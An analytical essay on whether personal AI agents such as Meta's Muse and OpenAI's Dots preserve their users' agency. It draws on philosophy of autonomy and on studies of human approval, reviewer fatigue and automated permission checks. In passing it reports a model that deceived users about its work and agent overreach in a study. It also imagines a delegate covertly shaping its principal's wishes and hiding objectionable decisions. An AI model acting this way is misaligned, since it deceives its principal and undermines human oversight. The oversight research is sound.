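# Whether personal AI delegates preserve or hollow out their principals' agency

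## What a personal AI delegate is and what is in dispute

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent that decides and acts for one person over time and across many matters. That person is its principal, the term lawyers and economists use for anyone who has someone else act on their behalf. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, a delegate keeps a record of what its principal wants, has access to accounts and messages, and keeps working when nobody is talking to it. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI began to offer agents of roughly this sort. The companies and some researchers expect these agents to increase human agency, meaning a person's capacity to form aims, choose among options and act on the choice. Others suspect that people will keep giving permission while the software makes the choices.

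Ruth, an invented example, is a 54-year-old bus-depot manager with high blood pressure, a pension, a son with asthma and a flat in a housing cooperative. Her delegate pays her bills and moves her savings, books her medical appointments, answers most of her messages, votes for her in the cooperative and works out how she might vote in public elections.

Suppose the delegate finds Ruth a cheaper mortgage, fills in the forms and asks whether to go ahead. If she says yes, she is giving an approval for an action the delegate has already worked out. A standing instruction lets the delegate act without asking each time. Ruth might tell it once to pay any bill under $200 from a firm she has paid before. A reserved decision is one that the delegate may prepare but only Ruth may make, and she could reserve decisions about surgery or her vote in a general election. An approval and a reserved decision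 may look much alike on a phone screen, but the delegate settles on a course of action before it asks for an approval, whereas a reserved decision stays open until Ruth chooses.

### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported that only adults in the United States could use it at first, for tasks from sending an email to setting up a business. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, the agent helps its user plan for a goal, then opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It requests approval before sending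 an email or making a purchase. Users set how much access it has, such as whether it can only read mail or also send it, and can inspect a log of its past and planned actions.

OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, for paying customers. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In one demonstration, a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot waits for approval before placing the order. The user makes those two decisions, but the Dot makes several more, including that it is time to eat and which two meals to show. Custom Rules let users block an action or require approval for it. Changing a password is always left to the user, which makes it close to a reserved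 decision. ChatGPT Work, an earlier OpenAI product, already spends hours on a complex assignment, and Dots can fix software bugs in the background. Programmers are by now familiar with describing a change, leaving, and coming back to finished code.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a short trial of a Dot by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. The Dot turned down a radio request that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton could have done all of this without help and could check it afterwards. Checking still matters, since OpenAI had just scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Funding matters too, because Meta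 plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions and so will earn more when users buy more.

Some potential customers are holding back for now. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he would love the help but would not give Muse or Dots access to his email, bank details or health records, because attackers could exploit the agents or the agents might exceed their instructions.

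### The proposal that everyone should have one

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg promised every person an "exceptionally capable personal agent" for health, money, relationships and work, with free versions for billions of people. Part of his argument is that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when in the wrong, whereas he expects trials to be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. The agents would have to share their users' goals and not Meta's. Zuckerberg adds that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, their makers will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. This inference is weak because wide use would show that people trust their agents, and an agent that is good at pleasing its user could win that trust without deserving it.

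Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, develops the proposal much further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He begins with the economist Ronald Coase's argument about harmful side effects. A factory and the neighbours who breathe its smoke could strike a deal that suits both better than a ban or no limits at all, if bargaining is easy. It seldom is, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose one rule on everybody. Krier expects AI agents to bring these transaction costs close to nothing. Each person would have a "fiduciary extension of yourself" (a fiduciary has a duty to act in the client's interest), which would learn its principal's preferences through long conversation and bargain over them with millions of other agents.

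On Ruth's street, her delegate would broadcast a high price for diesel trucks to pass, because her son has asthma. A truck's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour, then either pay Ruth and her neighbours or take the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needed the road, everyone's agents would drop their prices at once. Krier does not suppose that people would approve these bargains themselves, since each takes a fraction of a second. The delegate would rely on standing instructions and its estimate of what Ruth would accept.

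In another of Krier's cases, a health insurer's agent calculates what Ruth's diet will probably cost and offers her a lower premium if she lets her delegate discourage sugary purchases. The delegate would then influence Ruth's behaviour as well as act for her, though with her consent. In politics, Krier imagines agents that deliberate for their principals, hand votes on particular subjects to trusted people and look for compromises continuously instead of once every few years. Money would decide commercial questions, and equal votes would decide matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. Governments might provide vouchers, a basic allowance of computing power or a "right to an agent" so that poor people also have an advocate.

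Krier concedes that the delegate's picture of its principal will never be perfect, and that the hardest part is designing an agent loyal to its user and showing that it is loyal. Krier also accepts that somebody has to decide who holds which right before the bargaining starts, because a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply to get cash, and that the state must still stop anyone who means to release a pathogen, because no bargain will. For loyalty, Krier relies mainly on competition, in which users leave a bad agent because switching is easy. This may be true of an agent that handles a parking dispute, but a delegate that has spent ten years learning Ruth's habits would be hard to leave unless she could take the record with her.

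In the position paper *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) define human agency as the ability to set and revise goals, to choose which decisions to delegate, and to redirect action when circumstances change. By that definition, a person who chooses to have a delegate pay the bills is exercising agency. They want agents that carry out a person's commitments without reminders. If a work trip clashed with a meeting that Ruth had promised to attend at her son's school, the delegate would look for a later departure and consult her only if neither the trip nor the meeting could be moved. Their roadmap runs from agents that automate parts of a task to agents that make all the decisions in an agreed domain, with people auditing afterwards. At every stage, the user can revise the goals or revoke the delegation.

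They also propose a way to keep score, the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP

Here U is the value the agent delivers, less its running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1. P is the effort of overseeing the agent, as a share of the effort the person would have spent doing the work alone, and λ sets how heavily P counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two delegates serve Ruth equally well, with U at 0.8. Overseeing the first takes 40% of the effort she would have spent doing the work herself, and overseeing the second takes 10%. The first scores 0.6 and the second 0.75.

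This is sensible for tedious work. But in the version of the index that Wu and colleagues spell out, the burden includes the complexity of the decisions a person has to make. The score falls whether Ruth spends an hour correcting a wrong address or an hour wondering whether to have an operation. Wu and colleagues could reply that value includes what the user finds worthwhile, so the hour might also raise U for someone who prizes deciding. It would still count as a burden under P. Other things equal, a developer who trained agents to maximise the index would be training them to leave their principals less to decide.

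### Five roles for the person

Designers choose how much a delegate leaves to its principal, and even a very capable agent can stop and ask at every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore ranks agents by the role that remains for the user, from most involved to least.

| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can do | Ruth's pension |
|---|---|---|---|
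| Operator | Helps on request | Plans and directs the whole job | Ruth picks the funds and has the delegate look up fees |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and takes over any task | They divide the research, and Ruth can take over the delegate's share |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and advice | Gives feedback, asks for changes, pauses the work | The delegate drafts a plan and asks when she hopes to retire |
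| Approver | Works alone and asks only when it gets stuck or before consequential steps | Says yes or no, and names in advance the actions that need approval | The delegate chooses a fund and asks her to confirm the transfer |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the log and can shut the agent off | The delegate moves the money |

The roles apply better to kinds of decision than to people. Ruth may be an operator for surgery, an approver for her mortgage and an observer for the electricity bill. Muse makes its users approvers when it is about to send an email, and closer to consultants when it draws up a year's exercise plan with them.

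The scale does not account for who starts the work or how carefully the user reviews it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but a delegate that runs for years will start much of its work unprompted, and whoever starts a task has already decided that it deserves attention. The scale also puts an approver who studies each proposal on the same level as one who taps yes without reading. Feng and colleagues list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions.

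### A delegate that outthinks its principal

Muse and Dots mostly run errands that their users could run themselves and can check. A delegate that outthinks its principal in every field is a harder case. Ruth already depends on people who know more than she does, such as her doctor and the cooperative's lawyer. But she can ask a second doctor, she can compare the lawyer's advice with what happened to her neighbours, and she knows her own life better than either of them. Those checks fail against a delegate that is better than she is at medicine, law and finance, and at predicting how she will react to a proposal. Her second opinion would probably come from another delegate of the same kind, whose reasoning she could follow no better.

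Approval would also lose its ordinary purpose. People approve Muse's purchases to catch mistakes. If Ruth's delegate almost never errs by her own standards, most mistakes will come from her refusing requests she should have approved. Feng and colleagues similarly note that users who cannot understand the information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. In their suggested autonomy test, evaluators start with no human help and add it only until the agent succeeds often enough, so an agent that succeeds alone is rated at the observer level. A delegate far more capable than Ruth would be rated there for nearly everything she does. She would keep a larger role only if someone designed it in, since the delegate would no longer need her help. Experience with today's products can show how people respond to requests for approval, but it is little evidence of how useful their approval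 is when they cannot follow the reasons behind the request.

### Freedom or ratification

Those who think delegation frees people can point to how little Ruth decides now. Her employer chose her pension fund. She has never read her insurance policy, she takes whatever appointment the receptionist offers, and she misses the cooperative's meetings because they fall during her late shift. Custom, other people's convenience and her exhaustion settle these matters, and a delegate would for the first time settle them according to what she wants. Rich people have long paid accountants, lawyers and secretaries for such help, and few would say it stops them from running their own lives. Ruth would get the same help and have more time for the aims she cares about.

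People who hold the opposing thesis accept that Ruth's affairs would go better, but object that she would have too little part in running them. The delegate found the mortgage, ruled out the others, chose when to ask her and wrote the summary she read, and all she did was agree. An accountant does this for one part of a client's life, but Ruth's delegate would do it for her money, health, friendships and politics together, until she spent most of her days agreeing to its proposals. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, stress that the human remains the principal even when software exercises the authority, and they ask how to expand human agency without replacing it. They want delegation that people can see and withdraw, and agents that do not lock their users in. These are good safeguards, but a right to withdraw authority helps Ruth only if she can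 tell when to use it.

Evidence can help answer some of the disputed questions, such as how closely people examine what they approve and whether the delegate has changed the wishes it serves, but not all of them. Suppose the cooperative is voting on whether to sell its garden. Ruth's delegate correctly predicts that she would vote against the sale and casts her vote, and the garden stays. She has the result she would have wanted and a free evening, but she took no part in the decision and didn't hear the neighbour who might have changed her mind. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether agency requires making the choice oneself or only getting the result one would want, and philosophers disagree about this.

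## What it takes to be the author of one's own decisions

When the delegate voted to save the cooperative's garden, Ruth got the result she would have chosen, but she did not choose it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen holds that people can be free in this way. His argument grew out of the liberal paradox, a theorem he published in 1970 about rules for turning individual preferences into a choice for society. Sen proved that if such a rule works whatever people prefer and follows any preference that everybody shares, it cannot also guarantee even two people the last word on a private matter of their own. Philosophers then disagreed about what having the last word means.

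*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) sets out the two main readings of having the last word. The narrow reading requires control, which means that people make the choice themselves. The broad reading requires only effective power, which means that the outcome depends on what they would have chosen, whoever carries it out. Sen defends the broad reading, and wrote in 1983 that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate." He gives the case of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know the patient would refuse it, even though they believe it would improve the patient's chances. Sen thinks the doctors have served the patient's liberty, although the patient controls nothing.

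Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, argues that having a choice can matter as well as the result. In standard consumer theory, a shopper loses nothing if every item disappears except the one she was going to buy. Sen points out that this makes sense only if having a choice is worth nothing in itself. He also compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Effective power therefore requires that a different wish would have led to a different outcome. If Ruth's delegate would have voted against the sale whatever she thought about the garden, she got the result she wanted by luck and had no power over it.

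Critics have attacked this position from opposite sides. Sugden, in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, argues that Sen's defence of the theorem fails and that it still rests on a misleading picture of liberty. Robert Nozick had objected earlier that a right leaves some matter for its holder to settle, so it is wrong to look for whether outcomes match preferences. G. A. Cohen objected instead that Sen asks people to do too much, and called his picture of a good life "athletic". Pettit replies that Sen's broad reading lets other people do the work, as long as the person's preferences determine what those people do.

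### The kindly master

Pettit agrees that effective power is the right idea but makes it stricter. Ruth must regularly get what she prefers because she prefers it, and she must be able to get the alternative if she prefers that. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

Pettit adds that her power must not depend on anyone's favour. Suppose a master lets a servant do as she likes because he is fond of her. He could still stop her tomorrow on a whim, so she has to keep him pleased. Pettit denies that anyone who depends on a "kindly or gullible or evadable master" is free. Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* recounts how Pettit later explained the idea through Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and indulges her, but law and custom leave him in charge. Pettit calls the freedom that Nora lacks non-domination.

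This condition allows for helpers. Pettit accepts that people may act for Ruth without consulting her if she would review the arrangement once the results stopped matching her preferences. He calls this virtual control. A delegate that Ruth can correct or dismiss could meet the condition. That would be harder if she could not tell when the delegate had stopped following her wishes, or if the company that runs it could change the delegate's behavior without asking her. A company with that power would be a kindly master even if it never used it.

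### Where the wish comes from

So far, the argument has taken Ruth's preferences as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. A person could have a lot of freedom but little autonomy.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, which they shape through successive decisions. They need the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the second condition with two examples. A man trapped for life in a pit has enough food, but his only choices are trivial, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A woman on a desert island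 spends all her time escaping a fierce animal, so all her choices are about staying alive. Neither has an adequate range of options, even though both make choices all day.

Raz is concerned with how a whole life goes, so Ruth could hand over many decisions and still be part author of her life. She would still need to make some of the decisions that shape it, choosing from options that differ in ways she cares about. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks the requirement is more demanding than most people suppose, and argues against Raz that some people may need access to options that are in some respects immoral. If so, a delegate that left every betting company out of Ruth's job search might narrow her options too much, even if all the jobs it showed her were good.

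In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt holds that people have free will when they can bring the desires that move them into line with the ones they want to be moved by. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as a wish that some particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on a will he does not want to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who does not care which of his desires he acts on.

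Frankfurt later added that if people identify with a desire, how they came to identify with it makes no difference to their freedom. This is hard to accept if someone else deliberately planted the desire. Garnett, in *Autonomy as Social Independence*, defends nearly the opposite view, that people are autonomous to the extent that they resist subjection to "foreign wills".

### Valdman's experts

Mikhail Valdman's "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010) challenges the assumption that it matters who makes a person's decisions. Suppose Ruth lets her doctor choose her blood-pressure tablets and doesn't feel that her life is any less her own. Suppose also that there are experts who understand her deepest values and have no aims of their own that would influence their choices. Judged by her values, they would choose her job, home and investments better than she would.

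The example excludes bad experts and side effects, so Ruth can't object that real experts make mistakes, take commissions and misread their clients, or that people who never decide anything may lose the ability to. If she still refuses, she must think that making her own decisions is valuable in itself, even when she decides less well than the experts would. Valdman finds no good argument for this, and holds that people have reason to want a life that fits their own values, which the experts can provide.

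*Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists Valdman among the critics of autonomy, though Valdman's argument leaves much of autonomy intact. The experts do not tell Ruth what to care about, and she hired them herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that governing oneself does not guarantee the opportunities one most wants, which is why the offer is tempting.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) raises much the same question about artificial general intelligence, a system generally more capable than people. Even if such a system shared human values perfectly, people who followed its advice would live better "at the cost of" their freedom. Valdman would ask what that loss is. On Sen's broad reading, there might be no loss, provided the system would have given different advice if people had wanted something else. Pettit would say people had lost their freedom if they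 could no longer stop following the advice, however good it was.

Pettit's objection therefore applies even to experts who never misbehave, because Ruth would be at their mercy. But it concerns the terms on which she hires them. If she can follow what they are doing and dismiss them, the objection no longer applies, but Valdman's question is still unanswered.

### What the experts could not give her

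One reply is that some good things have to be one's own doing. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) analyses an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its result. Ruth achieves something if she turns round a failing depot herself, but not if experts do it while she sleeps. Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) describes a similar view of what makes a life go well, on which it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships they strongly identify with, and this takes an active and engaged life.

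Valdman has a fair answer. Good experts would know that Ruth values achievement, so they would find her a struggling depot to turn round and let her do it herself. Achievement gives her a reason to do difficult things, but not obviously a reason to decide which ones. The appeal to achievement is stronger when deciding is itself a large part of the difficulty, as it is in bringing up a son or building a career over thirty years, but it is very weak for choosing a mortgage.

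John Stuart Mill valued judgement for its own sake. In *On Liberty* (1859), he granted that someone might be guided along a good path without ever using their own judgement, but asked what that person would be worth as a human being. He thought that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only when they choose. *Why Think for Yourself* (Matheson 2021) presents a parallel puzzle about belief, in which thinking for oneself is almost never the best available way to reach the answer, yet a healthy intellectual life seems to include some of it. One explanation is that it is easier to borrow an answer than an understanding of why it is right. Ruth might learn from an expert that she should leave the depot without understanding what was wrong with staying.

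*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) raises a practical version of this concern with the example of a highly reliable algorithm that selects candidates for government jobs. The paper argues that when people cannot see how such a system reaches life-changing decisions, the system can keep them from shaping their lives as they prefer, even if it is fair and accountable. Ruth's experts could explain themselves, but if she has to work through the explanation well enough to plan around it, she is again doing some of the work she paid them to do.

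Lillehammer (2012), in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person*, partly supports Valdman's side. A shopper choosing toothpaste normally thinks about the toothpaste, not about exercising autonomy. Likewise, it would be strange for Ruth to take a worse job just to have picked it herself. These examples show that people seldom choose for the sake of choosing, but not that choosing is worthless. Friendship is valuable even though people helping a friend move house are thinking about the boxes.

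Lillehammer also describes people who hand over decisions because they value governing themselves, such as someone with constant panic attacks who goes into treatment voluntarily, hoping to get the decisions back. Valdman's clients need not hope to get theirs back, and Mill would object most to this.

Another reply questions whether the experts could do what Valdman imagines. The philosopher Kirwin notes that two people can choose different careers, or different people to marry, without either making a mistake. The same may be true of two careers open to one person. Suppose Ruth could run a depot or train young drivers, and her values do not favour either job over the other. An expert then has no better choice to find. If she chooses to train drivers and commits herself to it, she will come to care about new things, and the choice will have helped to make her who she is. Valdman could say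 that an expert might as well toss a coin for her, but then the coin, and not her values, would settle what she comes to care about. The claim that experts would do better by her own values therefore fails for decisions of this kind, which are probably common among large decisions and rare among household bills.

### One job, chosen four ways

Suppose a hospital needs someone to run its patient transport. The job has no late shifts, and Ruth would be good at it. In each of four versions of the story, her delegate gets her this job and she is content with it.

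(a) Ruth tells the delegate to find her a management job that has no late shifts, is within half an hour of home and pays at least what she earns now, and to accept the best offer. It does so.

(b) The delegate arranges the move and sends her a summary. Ruth taps yes without reading it.

(c) The delegate predicts that she would want the job and accepts it without asking.

(d) Ruth wants to stay at the depot. For six months the delegate puts stories about burnout in her morning news and brings up her missed evenings at home, without telling her why. She comes to want a change, reads the hospital's offer carefully and accepts it.

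| Version | Control | Effective power (Sen) | Part authorship (Raz) | Endorsed desire (Frankfurt) | No master (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Instruction | Partly: she sets the terms and the delegate picks the job | Passes | Passes, if she had real alternatives | Passes, if she endorses the wish behind the instruction | Passes, if she can stop the delegate and nobody else can redirect it |
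| (b) Unread approval | In form only | Passes only if the proposal already followed her wishes | Fails for this decision | Doubtful | Same as for (a) |
| (c) Prediction | Fails | Passes, if a different wish would have led to a different result | Fails for this decision | Does not apply, since no desire of hers moved her to act | Same as for (a), and she must be able to find out what it did |
| (d) Shaped wish | Passes at the moment of choice | Fails, if the delegate would have kept working on her until she agreed | Fails, because the delegate manipulated her | Passes, if she endorses the new wish | Fails, because the delegate could change her wishes without her leave |

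Ruth's unread approval adds little to the delegate's prediction. In both versions, whether the job follows her wishes depends on how well the delegate judged them, because she did not know what she was agreeing to. Her chance to say no is worth something, but she did not use it to consider the job. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes the general point that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control if that person only rapidly endorses a machine's option. Ruth probably approved because she wanted to clear the message from her screen. If she would be dismayed to learn that this desire had decided her career, then by Frankfurt's test she has something in common with the unwilling addict.

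Ruth is most active in version (d), where she reads the offer, thinks about it and decides. An observer who saw only that afternoon would rate it above the other three. On Sen's and Pettit's accounts, the problem is that Ruth gets what she prefers only after somebody has changed her preference, which makes her like the prisoner who has learned to like prison. Frankfurt's later view cannot explain the problem, because Ruth identifies with her new wish and, on that view, it doesn't matter where the wish came from. This is good reason to think that endorsement alone is too weak a standard for anyone with a persuasive helper.

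Some influence of this sort is unplanned. *The social consequences of AI delegation* notes that language models carry values from their training and from corporate decisions, and that users who take the output as neutral information may adopt those values unknowingly. A delegate might steer Ruth towards hospitals only because its training data contained a lot of praise for caring professions. Garnett's account fits this case less well than it fits deliberate persuasion, because it is unclear whose will Ruth would be subject to.

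Valdman would accept (a) and (c), and would accept (b) if the proposal fitted Ruth's values. His verdict on (d) would depend on whether the delegate had changed her deepest values or only helped her see what they implied. Two other views could change the verdicts. Some philosophers judge a choice by what the person would want after full information and careful thought, and a few would count a suitable delegate as part of Ruth's own mind, which would make its choices hers.

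### Disputes about facts and disputes about the standard

Many entries in the table depend on checkable facts. An investigator could test whether version (c) gives Ruth effective power by changing the delegate's record of her wishes to show that she loves her late shifts, then seeing whether it still accepts the hospital's offer. The software's log would show how long the summary stayed open in version (b). Contracts and access rights would show whether the company could redirect the delegate without her consent, though it would be harder to establish that she could notice if this happened.

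Suppose the delegate passes all these checks. It predicts Ruth's choices correctly, it would have acted differently had she wanted something else, and she can dismiss it whenever she likes. This satisfies people who care about effective power, but people who agree with Mill still think Ruth should have made the choice herself. A better predictor would not change their minds, because they never doubted the prediction. Arguments about achievement, judgement and evenly balanced options are relevant to this disagreement, and they give her more reason to choose her own job than her own electricity tariff.

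Version (d) involves both kinds of dispute. Whether the burnout stories changed Ruth's mind is a factual question that one could investigate by comparing her with similar people who did not see them. Whether the delegate manipulated her also depends on how one distinguishes manipulation from advice. If the delegate had told her openly in March that it thought she should leave, and given the same stories as its reasons, Raz could accept her change of mind as her own.

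## Approving more decisions than a person can examine

Ruth could have read the summary of the hospital job before she approved it, but she could not have read everything her delegate does in a day. Suppose she has B minutes a day for reviewing, the delegate makes N decisions, and a proper look at one of them takes t minutes. The share she can examine is at most

B / (N × t)

If Ruth has 60 minutes a day and spends three minutes on each decision, she can examine 20. If her delegate makes 2,000 decisions a day, that is 1% of them, and examining them all would take 100 hours. One household could generate that many, since Krier's delegates would bargain over every truck that came down the street. Tapping yes to all 2,000 without examining them would take Ruth a little over an hour, at two seconds each.

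The formula is generous, because it assumes that the twentieth look is as careful as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. When the software referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Asking Ruth about every action could protect her less than asking about fewer. Because the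 simulation assumes a rate of tiring, it shows how the effect could arise but not how large it is in real people.

### Who picks the twenty

The delegate will usually pick the 20 decisions that Ruth sees. Suppose she would object to 20 of the 2,000 if she examined them all. A perfect selector would show her exactly those 20. A random draw would include one of them every five days on average, and a selector built to avoid arguments would never show her any. Ruth spends the same hour in each case, so what she can stop depends almost entirely on how the decisions are selected.

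Even an honest selector needs a standard for what deserves Ruth's attention. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious reviewer rated 45 of them safe to run without asking, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe, so a delegate following the cautious standard would have asked about more than twice as many actions. The actions were computer commands and the reviewers were simulated. People probably disagree more about which of a friend's messages Ruth should answer herself.

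The delegate also selects which options its principal sees within each decision. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants shop for their users. In some conditions, assistants running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal they received every time, and second and third proposals often won between 0% and 7% of the sales. If Ruth's delegate shopped like this, she would see a reasonable offer and have no way to tell that the delegate hadn't compared it with any others. Those models are old now, and a very capable delegate would probably compare thousands of offers, but Ruth would still see only the few it chose to show her.

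A good secretary makes the same kind of selection, and Ruth could have effective power provided the delegate reliably brings her every decision she would object to. But she can't check this from the 20 decisions it brings her, because any it wrongly left out would be among the other 1,980.

### While the delegate waits

Some decisions have short deadlines. Suppose a clinic holds a cancelled appointment open for ten minutes, and Ruth looks at her phone every two hours. She will see about one in twelve of these offers before it expires. Spending more time on reviews in the evening would not help, because the appointment would be gone by then.

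These windows are likely to shrink as agents deal with other agents. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents choose when they book things, cites the Magentic experiments as finding that response speed had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If Ruth wanted to rent out her parking space in such a market, a delegate that checked with her before making an offer would lose the customer to a neighbour's delegate that didn't check first.

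The delegate also follows some default when Ruth doesn't answer in time. It could let an offer lapse, accept it for her, or make a booking that she can cancel later. Letting an offer lapse is sensible for a timeshare but foolish for a hospital appointment. Whoever sets the default decides the outcome whenever Ruth answers too late, which may be most of the time. Forbidding the delegate to act without her approval doesn't avoid this, because she is then committed to whatever happens when it doesn't act.

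### The Flash Crash of May 2010

The 2010 "flash crash" is a well-documented case of automated action moving faster than people could review it. On the afternoon of May 6, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report by staff of the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". When the company had made a sale of this size before, using manual trading alongside several programs, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time they took 20 minutes. High-speed trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling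 them, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate that the futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. They conclude that the high-speed firms worsened the crash but did not cause it. An automatic five-second pause at the exchange ended the fall in the futures, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically so that staff could work out what was going on and whether the prices were real. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the securities. Others stopped trading. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the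 industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund company's staff had made a decision, much as Ruth does when she gives a standing instruction. They chose a program that ignored the price, and within minutes it was too late for anyone to reconsider. The pauses for human judgement also did harm, because a market can run out of buyers when many firms stop at once. If millions of delegates stopped to consult their principals during a bank run, the delay could also be harmful.

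These were simple programs, and a far more capable delegate would presumably notice that the price was collapsing. But it would also act much faster than Ruth could follow, and often in ways nobody could undo, such as sending her sister a message that Ruth can't take back once it has been read.

### What reviewers let through

The arithmetic sets an upper limit on how much people can examine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on how much they examine in practice. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The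 dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, so using both together would have stopped 89.6%.

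Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the files. Ruth might look harder at a payment from her own account. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and these commands were supposed to be easy to spot. The decline over a session probably reflects fatigue or habit, though testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier than the rest to begin with. The figures also compare the automated check with ordinary reviewing, and Anthropic concedes in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

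People do much better in easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who ruled on each action separately stopped 59.6% of the overreach. Their task was easier because they had only 18 requests to review, all in plain language, and more than a third were improper. Participants also paid attention to consequences. While 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, only 21% allowed a public post announcing the trip.

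They spent about eight seconds on each request. At that speed, Ruth could review about 450 of her 2,000 decisions in her hour. She might let through two in five of the improper actions she looked at, and she would be a poor judge of how well she was doing. Yan also tested two other ways of giving permission. One of them stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach, yet the people using it felt just as much in control.

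More capable delegates will not make people more attentive, so the decline over a long session will probably still occur. The rest of the comparison is weaker, because Anthropic's testers missed commands they could have understood, whereas Ruth may not understand her delegate's proposals.

### Automation bias

Besides fatigue, the explanation includes what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for information and thinking it over. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, cites a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ruth risks an error of omission whenever she assumes that the 1,980 decisions she did not see were fine.

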